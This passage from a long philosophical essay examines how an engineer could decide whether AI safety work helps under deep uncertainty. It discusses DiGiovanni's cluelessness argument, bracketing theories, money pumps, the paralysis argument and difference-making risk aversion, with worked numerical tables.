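DiGiovanni also offers a way of calculating under unawareness. The engineer would list the broad outcomes she can think of, add a catch-all for the rest, divide each outcome into more specific versions, and give each version a value. Since she doesn't know how likely the versions are, she would use several probability assignments. In his simplest example, after an AI takeover, either the AI makes only paperclips or humans keep a small share of the universe. One assignment gives these versions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and another reverses the figures. If the paperclip version were worth 0 and the other 1, an AI takeover would be worth 0.2 under the first assignment and 0.8 under the second.

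She would then calculate each action's expected value under every assignment. This gives each action a set of expected values, and DiGiovanni compares the sets using a version of the maximality rule. DiGiovanni rejects averaging each set into one number, because the average needs weights and she has no reason to choose some weights over others.

He applies the method to technical safety work. In his model, this work changes the probability of each of four long-run outcomes, but not how good each would be. In three of the outcomes, someone permanently sets civilisation's values and then begins to settle space.

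| Who fixes civilisation's values | Change in probability caused by the work | Value of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AIs that have disempowered humans | −0.02 to +0.01 | 0 to 1 |
| Relatively benevolent humans | −0.005 to +0.01 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Relatively malevolent humans | Whatever makes the four changes add up to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Any other future | −0.021 to +0.026 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

DiGiovanni calls these figures wild guesses. His point is that he has no reason to narrow them. The ranges for the changes in probability include both negative and positive values because the work might make an AI takeover less likely, but might also make it more likely by making companies complacent, speeding up AI development or drawing people away from something more useful. The values overlap because he doesn't know how much better humans would use the future than AI systems would.

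The total effect of the work is the sum of the four changes, each multiplied by the value of its outcome. DiGiovanni works out six cases, in three pairs. Each cell below lists the figures for AI, benevolent humans, malevolent humans and other futures, in that order.

| Case | Changes in probability | Values | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.020, +0.010, +0.001, +0.009 | 0.7, 2.0, −0.2, 0 | +0.0058 |
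| 2 | −0.020, +0.010, +0.001, +0.009 | 0.7, 0.2, −0.2, 0 | −0.0122 |
| 3 | −0.005, +0.010, +0.005, −0.010 | 0, 0.6, −0.1, 0.5 | +0.0005 |
| 4 | +0.005, +0.010, +0.005, −0.020 | 0, 0.6, −0.1, 0.5 | −0.0045 |
| 5 | −0.002, +0.002, 0, 0 | 0.1, 0.6, −0.5, −0.2 | +0.0010 |
| 6 | −0.002, +0.0004, 0, +0.0016 | 0.1, 0.6, −0.5, −0.2 | −0.0003 |

In Case 1, for example, the total is −0.020 × 0.7 + 0.010 × 2.0 − 0.001 × 0.2 + 0.009 × 0, or +0.0058. Case 2 differs only in the value of a future under benevolent humans, which falls from 2.0 to 0.2. The work still reduces the chance of an AI takeover by the same amount, but the futures it brings about are worth less than the ones it prevents. In Case 4 the work makes an AI takeover more likely and makes other futures, which would have been better, less likely. The work reduces the chance of an AI takeover equally in Cases 5 and 6, but in Case 6 most of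 that probability goes to other futures, such as a great war, which are slightly bad in this case.

The engineer wants to prevent a catastrophe for the sake of people now alive, so she can ignore the difference between Cases 1 and 2, which concerns the value of distant human civilisation. The difference between Cases 3 and 4 still contributes to the deadlock for her, because it concerns whether the work prevents AI takeovers or causes them. So does the difference between Cases 5 and 6, if the other futures include catastrophes that would kill the same people.

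The changes in probability, such as 0.02, look far too large for three years of one person's work, but this doesn't affect the argument. If every change were 10,000 times smaller, the totals would shrink by the same factor and keep their signs.

It matters more that DiGiovanni lets the estimates vary independently, which he admits is a simplification. Case 2, for example, combines a fairly good future under AI systems, worth 0.7, with a poor one under benevolent humans, worth 0.2. Someone might reject this combination on the grounds that whatever made the human future disappointing would probably spoil the AI future too. Rejecting enough such combinations could leave only totals with the same sign. The six cases show that the sign is undetermined if the ranges are this wide and the estimates vary this freely, but they don't show that we must accept those assumptions.

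DiGiovanni asks those who call the ranges arbitrary to explain why a single number would be any less so. Greaves and MacAskill believe that no plausible imprecision undermines the case for reducing AI risk, but he thinks they greatly understate the chance that such work backfires. Neither side has measurements that would settle how wide the ranges should be.

### Having to choose anyway

The most common reply is that the engineer has to do something, so she must be able to compare her options. DiGiovanni answers that having to choose between options doesn't give her a reason to rank one above another. Someone who has to name a number between one and ten can do so without thinking it better than the others. Likewise, the engineer will spend her three years somehow, but that doesn't show that her choice was best for the world.

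*The Cluelessness Horizon Argument*, an essay written in response to DiGiovanni, also starts from the premise that people must choose, but reaches a more careful conclusion. It argues that only consequences people can know something about can guide a choice, so their impartial reasons must come from those consequences alone. The other consequences still matter, but only in the way that events beyond anyone's control matter. DiGiovanni had already objected to a similar proposal because there are many ways to divide an action's effects into those one can judge and those one can't, and different divisions favour different actions. The essay responds by including every effect for which one can honestly estimate an expected value, and no others. Whether this form of bracketing works depends on whether the line between these effects and the rest can be drawn non-arbitrarily.

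### Exploiting incomplete preferences

Someone who leaves options unranked can also end up worse off after a series of choices, each of which the maximality rule permits. Suppose the engineer can run the campaign with the free advertising. She stays in her ordinary career instead, which the rule permits because neither option ranks above the other. A year later she leaves her career to run the campaign without the advertising, which the rule also permits. Even if the delay did no harm, she ends up with a worse campaign than the one she turned down. Philosophers call this a money pump, because in the usual version a trader charges for each exchange.

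Mogensen describes a version by the philosopher Adam Elga with two bets. Bet A pays $15 if some claim is false and costs $10 if it is true. Bet B pays $15 if the claim is true and costs $10 if it is false. Someone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But suppose her credences in the claim run from 0.3 to 0.7. The expected value of each bet then runs from −$2.50 to +$7.50, so the maximality rule permits her to refuse each one, and she can pass up a sure $5.

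Mogensen counts this as a drawback of the rule. He notes that we can call her irrational only if we deny that a series of individually rational choices is always rational. A defender of the rule might deny this and ask her to plan ahead, taking Bet B if she has refused Bet A. DiGiovanni makes a related reply to money pumps, which assume that the rational choice depends only on the options still open and not on those already given up. Without this assumption, the engineer can refuse the inferior campaign because she remembers turning down a better one.

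The exploitation argument is good evidence that she should consider her choices together, but it doesn't help her compare the campaign with her ordinary career. Even if she adopted a complete ranking to protect herself from exploitation, she would have no more reason than before to think that its top options were better for the world.

### Proving too much

Critics also say that the argument must be wrong because its conclusion is absurd. The previous section dealt with the sandwich version of this objection, but it is harder to answer for actions whose impartial value seems obvious. DiGiovanni accepts that, from an impartial perspective, even trying to prevent an obviously bad event isn't better, all things considered, than doing nothing. A critic who is more confident that this is false than that all three of his premises are true may reasonably conclude that one of the premises is false,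 even without knowing which.

DiGiovanni answers that people can't simply see which action has better total consequences. The total is a sum over an enormous number of possible effects, and a person's intuition about it is only as good as their grasp of those effects. This is a fair reply to someone who claims to perceive that preventing a war improves the next billion years. It is less effective against someone who thinks that an impartial person has a reason to prevent a war whether or not she can estimate the effects on the next billion years. That critic rejects the normative premise, which DiGiovanni himself calls underexplored and says he is fairly confused about.

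### Intuitions slightly better than chance

Some critics say that if the engineer's intuitions are unreliable but still right slightly more often than wrong, she should follow them whenever she has nothing better. They again cite the success of geopolitical forecasters. DiGiovanni objects that nobody has similar direct evidence that intuitions about total consequences are accurate. Success in forecasting wars weakly supports her intuitions about the distant future, but biases in which possibilities she thinks of count against them, and he sees no principled way to weigh the two. She also cannot use her intuition to decide how to weigh the evidence, because the intuition is itself part of that evidence.

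Even if she trusts the intuition a little, it may, like the free advertising, leave the deadlock in place. Suppose her sense that technical work will help leads her to move 0.1 of her credence from Situation C to Situation A under every weighting. Technical work is worth 9 millionths more in A than in C, so its expected value rises by 0.9 millionths under each weighting. Under the most pessimistic weighting, it rises from −1.0 to −0.1 millionths, which is still worse than doing nothing. But if the evidence justified moving a little more than 0.11, technical work would beat doing nothing under all three weightings. DiGiovanni's reply therefore depends on how far evidence can move her credences compared with how widely they spread. He thinks the spread is far too wide for any available evidence to overcome.

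### The 2026 essay competition

In 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, held a competition for essays criticising DiGiovanni's argument and received 76 entries. The organisers left some out of the published collection, *Selected Cluelessness Critique Competition Entries*, because they engaged too little with the argument or were AI-written and barely readable. The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, whose work DiGiovanni draws on, and they awarded a first prize of $2,500 and joint second prizes of $1,500 each.

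One winning essay argues that even someone who accepts imprecise credences can rank some actions. Suppose the engineer could compromise by splitting her three years between communication and technical work, but the time lost in switching would make the result 0.1 millionths worse than the average of the two options under every weighting. The maximality rule permits this compromise because neither communication nor technical work beats it under all three weightings. But she could also toss a coin to decide which of the two to do for all three years. Before the toss, the expected value is the average of the two options, which is 0.1 millionths better than the compromise under every weighting. She therefore has an impartial reason to prefer the coin toss.

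Under standard assumptions, for any action that is never best, some way of randomising over other actions beats it under every weighting. The essay recommends excluding such actions and choosing one that is uniquely best under at least one weighting. This is an ingenious answer to the claim that nothing can be ranked, but it doesn't decide between the engineer's original options, since each is uniquely best under one of her weightings. One of the judges also thought that being best under at least one weighting was very weak support for an action. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be the best option under one weighting and terrible under another that favours leaving and campaigning for a pause.

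In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Magnus Vinding criticizes the maximality rule for being all or nothing. Adding a single weighting that reverses the order of two options can leave them unranked, however firm the preference was before, as the engineer's last weighting does. He suggests comparing options by degree. One of his formulas subtracts the midpoint of the second option's range of expected values from the midpoint of the first's, then divides by the sum of half the widths of the two ranges. Technical work ranges from −1.0 to +1.7, so its midpoint is 0.35 and half its width is 1.35. Doing nothing has a value of exactly zero, so technical work scores 0.35/1.35, or +0.26, against it. Communication, which ranges from −1.8 to +1.0, scores −0.29 against doing nothing. The engineer would therefore mildly prefer technical work to doing nothing, and doing nothing to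 communication.

These scores depend only on the ends of the ranges. If her most pessimistic weighting gave Situation C a credence of 0.8 instead of 0.6, with 0.1 each for A and B, the lowest value of technical work would be −2.0, and its score would fall to −0.08. Under the formula, a single dissenting weighting no longer prevents a ranking, but the scores depend on how extreme that weighting is. One judge objected that the limits of a person's set of credences are hopelessly fuzzy in practice, so she may be unable to say even that one option is better to some degree.

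The other prize-winning argument was a defence of one form of bracketing. The judges saw promise in all these approaches but wrote that their minds had "not been significantly changed". They did not award the additional prize of up to $50,000, which remains open. Their verdict is weak evidence that the argument against ranking options is sound, because two of the judges had published versions of it and the third had contributed to one. It does show that a well-publicised search found no objection that the argument's defenders considered decisive.

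### Reasons the argument does not touch

The argument concerns only impartial reasons. Even if it succeeds, the engineer still has every reason she had to be honest, keep her promises, show compassion and look after the people who depend on her. DiGiovanni says that values like these can guide action even if nobody knows the total consequences. If she campaigns, she should not exaggerate the danger to frighten voters. If she has promised a colleague to finish a safety project, she has a reason to finish it. A reader of Lenman could likewise condemn Hitler's decision without calculating its effects on later centuries.

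The argument doesn't favour doing nothing either. Her ordinary career also has consequences she can't foresee, and DiGiovanni denies that inaction has any special standing. If she can't rank technical work above doing nothing, she can't rank it below either, and she would be wrong to call her ordinary career the safe choice on these grounds.

It is less clear how her other reasons should combine with impartial ones she can't assess. If she weighs everything on one scale, a promise to a colleague is just another small bonus and, like the free advertising, leaves the options unranked. To act on the promise, she has to treat it as a separate kind of reason that can decide the matter when impartial reasons don't. Many people already think of promises and honesty this way. A strict consequentialist can't, because she thinks that only consequences matter, so she would have no reason to choose one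 option over another.

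## Deciding only by the effects one can judge

An impartial person who can't rank her options by all their consequences might still choose by some of them. Most people think it better to save one child from malaria than to grant another child a wish, even after hearing that nobody knows how bednets will affect the next million years. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, turn this intuition into a theory on which a person should set aside, or bracket, the consequences she is clueless about and choose by the rest. The theory starts from the view of DiGiovanni, one of its four authors, that total consequences are usually too unclear to compare.

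A person who uses bracketing gives the unknown effects no weight because, as far as she can tell, they favour neither option. She doesn't assume that they cancel out, as Greaves argues they do in cases of simple cluelessness. They may in fact be enormous and strongly favour one option.

### A child, a wish and the future

She has to divide up the effects before she can say which ones she can judge. Kollin and colleagues divide them by location of value, meaning who or what the good or harm happens to. The locations could be people, short episodes in people's lives, or regions of space and time. One option is better than another for a group of locations if it gives the group at least as much expected welfare under every probability assignment in her set, and more under at least one. If some assignments favor one option and some favor the other, she is clueless about that group.

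Their main example is Mogensen's choice between two charities, with future people treated as a single location and invented units of welfare.

| Gift | Child at risk of malaria | Child who wants a wish | Future people if resources run out | Future people if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria Foundation | 10 | 0 | −100 | +50 |
| Make-A-Wish Foundation | 0 | 1 | −100 | +50 |

Suppose the donor's credence that resources will run out is 0.3 if she gives to Make-A-Wish, but anything from 0.2 to 0.8 if she gives to the Against Malaria Foundation, because she can't tell how a larger population would affect resources. The expected welfare of future people is then +5 with the first gift and between −70 and +20 with the second. The benefit to the children is 1 with Make-A-Wish and 10 with the Against Malaria Foundation. Adding this gives a total of 6 for Make-A-Wish and between −60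 and +30 for the Against Malaria Foundation, so she can't rank the gifts. But if she brackets future people, she compares only the benefits to the children and should give to the Against Malaria Foundation.

The paper's range starts at 0.3, not 0.2, so the example fails. With 0.3 as the lower limit, bednets never make future people better off and nearly always make them worse off. The donor is then not clueless about these effects, and by the paper's definitions neither version of the theory recommends the bednets. The slip is easy to repair, but it shows that bracketing stops helping once distant effects lean even slightly in one direction.

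### Two versions of the theory

In bottom-up bracketing, the chooser assesses locations one at a time and drops those about which she is clueless. She then adds up each option's expected welfare at the remaining locations and compares the totals. In top-down bracketing, she instead finds every group of locations about which she is not clueless and which she couldn't enlarge in any way without becoming clueless. She ranks one option above another if it is at least as good for all of these groups and better for at least one.

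The two versions give the same answer about the charities but can give different ones in other cases. Suppose Options X and Y affect three people, and their outcomes depend on an event the chooser knows nothing about, so her credence in it spans the whole range from 0 to 1.

| | Ann | Ben | Cal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, if the event happens | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| X, if it doesn't | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
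| Y, if the event happens | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Y, if it doesn't | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

She can't say which option is better for Ben or for Cal, so under bottom-up bracketing she ignores both and chooses X, which is better for Ann. Yet Y produces 9 more units of welfare in total whatever happens, and Kollin and colleagues reject the bottom-up version for this reason. Under top-down bracketing she chooses Y, because she isn't clueless about the effects on all three people taken together.

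Either version may also fail to give an answer. If one option might help Ann and can't hurt her, while the other might help Ben and can't hurt him, the decision-maker knows which option is better for each person. But if she has no idea which benefit is more likely, she is clueless about the effects on Ann and Ben together and has no basis for favoring either of them.

### From cluelessness to malaria nets

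Kollin and colleagues argue that bracketing favours causes with near-term benefits. People usually know more about their effects on the near future than on the distant future, so they will usually bracket the distant future. Defenders of long-term work reply that some events, such as extinction, would settle the future permanently, and that nobody is clueless about whether extinction is bad. Kollin and colleagues answer that we may still be clueless about whether an action makes such an event more likely. They take examples from the philosopher Simon Friederich: cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and invite a first strike, research meant to prevent pandemics could help someone build a bioweapon, and publicity about catastrophic risks could give malicious people ideas.

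However, the engineer can't dismiss existential risk as a matter for the distant future, because a catastrophe within decades would kill people now alive. Suppose that by staying in her ordinary career, she can pay for nets that protect 1,000 children and lower each child's probability of dying by 1,000 millionths, which saves one life in expectation. Under her three weightings, the effect of technical work on everyone's probability of dying in a catastrophe ranges from a decrease of 1.7 millionths to an increase of 1.0 millionths. The 1,000 children are clearly better off with the nets, and she is clueless about the other eight billion people. Under bottom-up bracketing, she leaves out the eight billion and should keep her career and donate. Under top-down bracketing, she can add nearly 600,000 other people to the children before the comparison becomes unclear, but the nets are better for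 every group the method allows.

The figures make this advice hard to accept. Technical work might, in expectation, save 13,600 of the eight billion people now alive or kill 8,000 of them, and she would ignore both possibilities for the sake of one life. The advice also depends on her most pessimistic weighting. If she found a reason to reject it, technical work would save at least 2,700 living people in expectation and communication at least 2,400. She would no longer be clueless about the effects on people now alive, and bracketing would favour either kind of work over malaria nets. The case for the nets therefore requires both that she is ignorant of the distant future and that she cannot tell whether her work makes living people safer. Friederich's examples give some support to the second condition, since a nuclear first strike or a bioweapon would kill living people too.

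If the engineer is clueless about everyone's survival, she can decide between communication and technical work only by their other near-term effects. Research might make today's AI systems more dependable for their users, and a campaign might win rules that protect people from fraud. But a small benefit to a user wouldn't count, because a tiny increase in the user's risk of death could outweigh it. For someone with forty years to live, an added one-in-a-million risk of death means an expected loss of about 21 minutes of life, so the user is clearly better off only if the research is worth more to them than that. The engineer would be choosing between two ways of preventing extinction by their side effects.

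### Rankings that go round in a circle

Both versions of bracketing can rank three options in a cycle. Kollin and colleagues give an example with two people, here called Dora and Eli, and again an event the chooser knows nothing about.

| Option | Dora | Eli, if the event happens | Eli, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Q | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| R | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The chooser is clueless about whether P or Q is better for Eli, so she brackets him and prefers P because it is better for Dora. She prefers Q to R for the same reason. But R is better than P for Eli by at least 8 units whatever happens, which outweighs Dora's loss of 2, so she prefers R to P. Her preferences form a cycle because she brackets Eli in the first two comparisons but not in the third.

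Some philosophers think "better than" can't form a cycle. The paper replies that the ranking may describe what she ought to choose from each pair rather than which option is better. If she faces all three options at once, she can use a rule that excludes an option only when some alternative beats both it and everything it beats. Under this rule, she may choose any of P, Q and R.

A series of choices is more troublesome. Suppose she has P and can exchange it for P-minus, which is slightly worse for both Dora and Eli. If she refuses, she can exchange P for Q, and if she refuses that, she can exchange P for R. Reasoning backwards, she expects to take R at the last stage. At the second stage she would therefore be choosing between Q and R, and would take Q. So her first choice is between P-minus and Q, and bracketing prefers P-minus because it is better for Dora. She gives up P for something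 worse, though she could have kept P by refusing every exchange.

To prevent this, Kollin and colleagues have her compare total welfare before she brackets anyone. She discards every plan that, at some stage, has a lower total under every credence than another plan still open to her. R always has a higher total than P and P-minus, so she discards the plans that end with either of those. Only Q and R remain, and she then brackets Eli and plans to take Q.

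The reply works, but she ends up with Q even though bracketing ranks P-minus above it in a direct comparison. The paper accepts this result on the grounds that clear differences in total welfare should take priority. It is more critical of how its rule treats information. Learning something might let her judge effects that she now has to bracket, but the rule may not recommend learning it even when she obviously should. This is a serious gap for the engineer, whose problem is that she doesn't know which situation she is in.

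### Whose effects count as one effect

DiGiovanni objects that different ways of dividing up effects favour different actions. A donor who gives bednets, for example, can say that she is confident about saving a child and clueless about everything else, which favours the gift. She could just as well say that she is confident her gift slightly raises the risk of extinction, making some vast and happy future less likely, and that she is clueless about everything else, including the child. Dividing the effects this way counts against the gift.

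Fixing the locations in advance prevents this sort of cherry-picking, but she still has to decide what the locations are, and her decision can change the answer. If Ben and Cal lived in the same region and she treated it as one location, the region would get 20 units from Y and 10 from X whatever happened. Bottom-up bracketing would then favor Y instead of X.

People are the obvious locations, since they are the ones who benefit or suffer. But almost anything the engineer does will change who is born later. Clifton (2025), in *Bracketing cluelessness*, points out that each option may be better for a different huge number of happy people who would exist only if she took it, leaving her with clear beneficiaries on both sides and no way to add them up. Using regions of space and time avoids this problem, because the same region may contain different happy people depending on her choice, and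 she can bracket it if she doesn't know which option is better there. However, regions don't seem to matter morally, and Clifton admits that this leaves an unattractive choice between a well-motivated theory that gives little guidance and a poorly motivated one that gives more.

*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous entry in the essay competition, defends bracketing by person. On this view, altruistic reasons come from individuals, so the chooser should consider each person's whole prospect, near and distant effects together, and ask which option that person would want. Ann would strongly want X. Ben and Cal, knowing only what the chooser knows, could reasonably accept either. Since Ann objects to Y and nobody objects to X, the chooser should choose X, even though Y always has the higher total. Impartial Partially adds that top-down bracketing has arbitrary features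 of its own, such as giving a group of one person the same veto as a group of nearly everyone.

An example from the philosopher Shelly Kagan supports attending to individuals. Imagine infinitely many people, one at each whole-number level of welfare, positive and negative. If everyone gains 100 units, there is still exactly one person at each level, so someone who looks only at the overall pattern sees no improvement, even though everyone is much better off. This is a good reason to keep track of who gains, but it doesn't justify choosing X. The chooser knows that either Ben or Cal will end up 20 units worse off under X than under Y, and not knowing which seems a poor reason to ignore the loss. Nobody can name in advance the people whose lives are at stake in an extinction risk or a vaccine either, and that too seems a poor reason to ignore what happens to them.

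Clifton, one of the competition's judges, found the essay's case compelling but wanted it to say more about people who may never exist, because considering them could leave the theory without a verdict. Impartial Partially answered that a theory should not give a verdict where none is warranted, and that either choice may be permissible when an action would save one person from malaria but might bring into existence someone who suffers terribly. That is reasonable for this example, but DiGiovanni pointed out that if such conflicts are everywhere, the theory no longer offers the practical guidance the essay promised. The engineer could avoid the problem by counting only people now alive, but she would need a moral reason for excluding everyone else, and bracketing doesn't supply one.

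In a comment on the essay, Toby Crisford offers a simpler counterexample. Suppose I can have a snack only by leaving broken glass that will probably injure someone in a hundred years, and my action will also have large long-term effects that I can't judge. Those effects might compensate the injured person, so I am clueless about whether she ends up better or worse off. I therefore bracket her and eat the snack. This seems wrong, since the only effects I can foresee are a small pleasure and a nasty injury. Impartial Partially replies that if the glass can still hurt someone, the future can't be so strange that I am clueless about her welfare, and that I have a duty not to injure people anyway. The first reply is fair, but the second no longer explains the case by consequences. Bracketing by person can discard a foreseeable harm just because the person harmed has an otherwise unpredictable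 life.

### Bracketing moral views

The same method may help with the engineer's promise to her colleague, which was too small to break the deadlock when she weighed it together with her impartial reasons. Suppose she gives a weight of 0.9 to an impartial view on which technical work is worth between −1.0 and +1.7, and a weight of 0.1 to a view on which keeping the promise is worth +1. If the two scales are comparable, the weighted sum runs from −0.8 to +1.63, so the wide range in the impartial view still prevents her from ranking technical work against doing nothing, even when she takes both views into account.

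DiGiovanni (2025), in *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing*, proposes bracketing entire moral views instead of people or regions. The engineer has no impartial reason to reject either option, so she sets the impartial view aside and keeps her promise. The same reasoning lets someone condemn pointless cruelty without first working out its effects on the distant future. It also avoids the problem of people who may never exist, because the engineer is dividing up moral views rather than beneficiaries.

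She still has to decide what counts as a single view. If keeping the promise meant concealing a safety problem from the public, she might treat honesty and loyalty as parts of one view or as two views that disagree, and DiGiovanni accepts that this choice can affect which options are permissible. Bracketing moral views can lead her to conclude that she should finish a project she promised to finish, but it doesn't help with her original question of whether the project will make a catastrophe less likely.

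## The case for doing nothing

"Doing nothing" can mean four different choices. A person might never act on existential risk and give it no thought. She might work on something else, whether an ordinary job or a cause whose benefits come sooner. She might leave the matter to others because she expects them to handle it better. Or she might work on the risk but decide against one doubtful action, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. In the three-option example, the engineer who does nothing is working on something else. Each choice needs its own defence, because a good reason not to publish instructions for making a virus does not justify giving up the study of pandemics.

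### Reasons for ignoring the risk

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above human level in a wide variety of domains. One proposal is to do nothing. Some of its defenders think AGI is too distant to worry about. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann calls ethical concern a scarce resource that people shouldn't waste on unlikely futures. Others expect AGI but see little danger in it, and a few wouldn't mind if it replaced us. Hugo de Garis, for example, writes that on a cosmic scale the survival of one planet's inhabitants is irrelevant.

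According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, anyone who completely ignores the risk must confidently believe at least one of four claims:

1. AGI is very remote.
2. AGI would pose no major risk.
3. Very little effective work is possible yet.
4. It would not matter if AGI destroyed humanity.

They reject all four. Experts disagree so much about when AGI will arrive that nobody should be highly certain that it is either remote or near. Early research might also show that whole classes of design are unsafe before anyone has invested heavily in them. They add that people generally think asteroid impacts are worth studying, even though the chance of one that threatens civilisation in the next hundred years is probably below 0.1 per cent.

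A person could also think several of the claims are about as likely as not. If she gave each of the four a probability of 0.5 and treated them as independent, the chance that all were false would be one in sixteen. That would be a reason to expect much less from work on AI, and perhaps to choose another cause, but hardly to ignore a danger of extinction.

The engineer hesitates because action might backfire, which is not one of the four claims. She can believe that AGI is near and dangerous, that useful work is possible and that human survival matters, and still fear that her own work would make things worse. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study existential risk, warn that exceptional measures against it can do harm. For instance, a government that takes emergency powers to stop a bioweapon may keep them afterwards. That risk is a good reason to decline a drastic measure, but three years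 of research or campaigning is much less drastic.

### Doing harm and allowing it

Many people think it is worse to do harm than to allow it. In a case by the philosopher Philippa Foot, you are driving to save five people from the tide, and the only route is a narrow path where you would run over and kill someone. Most people think you should let the five drown. *The paralysis argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) explains this judgment with two principles: reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing equal harm, and stronger than reasons to provide an equal benefit.

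If the engineer accepts these principles, she should give the negative entries in her table extra weight. This strengthens the case for doing nothing but doesn't settle it, because the result also depends on her credences. With equal credences in the three situations, communication is worth +1.0 millionths. If harms count double, its value becomes (1 + 8 − 12)/3, or −1.0, and technical work falls from +0.33 to −1.33, so she should do nothing. But with credences of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, technical work is still worth +0.4 after the doubling, and harms would have to count about 2.3 times as much as benefits before doing nothing became the best option.

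The engineer might object that if her campaign attracted reckless competitors to AI, they would be the ones doing harm. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the example of an arms trader who sells weapons to a brutal dictator. He shouldn't make the sale, even if the dictator would buy from someone else, so people can do harm through the choices of others. But the trader knows what the weapons are for, while the engineer only suspects that publicity might attract such competitors.

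More seriously, the two principles seem to condemn almost everything we do. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a pair of enchanted dice in a sealed box. You get $1 for shaking the box, and a low roll saves a life while a high roll kills someone. Anyone who accepts the principles should refuse, because the chance of saving a life doesn't make up for the chance of killing. Driving to the supermarket is similar. Like helping the old lady across the road, it can change who is born later, and some of those people will cause fatal accidents while others will prevent them. Greaves treats such effects as cancelling in expectation, but they don't cancel for someone who gives harms more weight than benefits. That person apparently ought to do as little as possible, and ideally sit motionless.

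MacAskill and Mogensen consider this conclusion absurd and treat it as a problem for the principles. One reply is that the drive makes nobody worse off in expectation, so nobody has grounds for complaint. In response, they imagine a community deciding whether to buy a self-driving ambulance that will run over a pedestrian whenever this saves more patients. They think buying it would be wrong, even though it might improve everyone's chances of survival. Someone who would buy the ambulance can resist their argument and approve of a campaign that might backfire but lowers everyone's risk on average.

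Another reply is that staying still can also do harm. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you stay there until she suffocates, you haven't merely allowed her to die. MacAskill and Mogensen aren't sure what makes this case special, but they expect inactivity to count as allowing harm in most other cases. They prefer to respond by accepting a highly demanding duty to benefit others, with a focus on the long term, so they intend their argument to lead away from inaction.

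Even if the argument for paralysis succeeded, it wouldn't support the engineer's ordinary career, because it also counts against everyday acts such as driving to the supermarket. To use it in favor of that career, she would have to count only the harms she has a specific reason to fear. This is a natural position, since she can explain how publicity might speed up AI but not how buying milk would. But she can't defend it by ignoring every harm below some fixed probability, because a chance small enough to ignore when one life is at stake may be too large to ignore when a million are. She also has specific reasons to think her work would prevent deaths, so she still has to decide how much more weight to give the harms it might cause than the deaths it would prevent.

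### Choosing by the worst case

A very cautious person might ignore her credences and judge each option by its worst entry in the table. The worst entries are −6 for communication, −3 for technical work and 0 for doing nothing, so an engineer who followed this rule would do nothing. The rule doesn't require the probabilities she finds hard to supply. It also keeps her from raising the risk, provided the table includes every situation.

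The drawback is that the rule gives a remote possibility as much weight as a near-certainty. If she were 99 per cent sure of Situation B and gave the remaining 1 per cent to C, a campaign would reduce the expected risk by 7.86 millionths, yet she would still reject it under the rule. She would also be ignoring the catastrophes she could have prevented. In Situation B, doing nothing leaves the risk 8 millionths higher than communicating would. An equally cautious person might instead try to limit how far her choice could fall short of the best option in the same situation. The largest shortfall is 8 millionths for doing nothing, 6 for communication and 10 for technical work, so she would communicate.

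The result changes again if she applies the worst-case rule to the total risk. Suppose that without her the probability of catastrophe is 5 per cent in Situation A, 10 per cent in B and 8 per cent in C. Her work changes these figures by only a few millionths, so B is the most dangerous situation whatever she does. The rule then favours communication, because that reduces the risk most in B. If C were the most dangerous situation, the rule would favour doing nothing. If she considers final outcomes instead of probabilities, she can't use the rule to choose between the options, because the worst outcome of each is extinction.

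### Fear of having made things worse

Some altruists care less about how bad the world could get than about the chance that their own efforts will achieve nothing or do harm. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) calls this difference-making risk aversion. In one of its examples, Evie has $1,000 to give away and thinks that reducing extinction risk has the higher expected value. But the chance that her money would prevent extinction is perhaps one in a trillion trillion, so she gives it to a global health charity, where it will probably do a modest amount of good. The engineer might keep her career and donate for the same reason. Greaves and colleagues believe such preferences are fairly common, although their evidence is anecdotal.

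They argue that a purely benevolent person wouldn't have these preferences. The table uses invented units to show how good the world will be after a coin toss.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Safe project | 20 | 10 |
| Risky project | 10 | 21 |

The safe project adds 10 units whichever way the coin lands, while the risky one adds either nothing or 21. Someone sufficiently averse to making no difference will choose the safe project. But the world has an even chance of ending up with 10 or 20 units in total under the safe project, and 10 or 21 under the risky one. Anyone who cared only about how well the world goes would choose the risky project.

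*Better difference-making views*, a forum post by St Jules (2024), uses a similar example to show how this attitude favours inaction. In the example, a tornado is equally likely whether or not you act, but acting changes the circumstances in which one occurs, so you might prevent a tornado or cause one. The world's prospects are the same either way, but someone averse to making things worse will prefer not to act. Since almost any action changes which distant harms occur, such a person would have a reason against almost every action.

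Groups can also do worse when every member is cautious in this way. In another example from Greaves and colleagues, Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project, which saves two lives but has a small harmful side effect, or a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the two risky projects would succeed. If both men choose safety, they save four lives but cause both harms, whereas two risky projects would save four lives without any harm. The engineer's options are only partly similar. If a colleague campaigned while she did technical work, their combined effect would be +7 in Situation A and +6 in B, but −9 in C, where both kinds of work backfire.

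These examples don't show that the engineer is wrong to fear having made things worse. Greaves and colleagues stop short of calling such preferences immoral, and suggest that they may express a desire for a meaningful life. But if the engineer stays in her career for that reason, she does so partly for her own sake. Someone who is risk-averse about how the whole world turns out might well have more reason to work against catastrophes.

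### When one optimist is enough

In 1859 the grazier Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, reportedly expecting that they "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced rabbits, but it took only one who thought it was a good idea. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) argues that this is a general problem when several well-meaning people can each take the same action alone, because the person who acts is likely to be the one who most overestimates the action's value.

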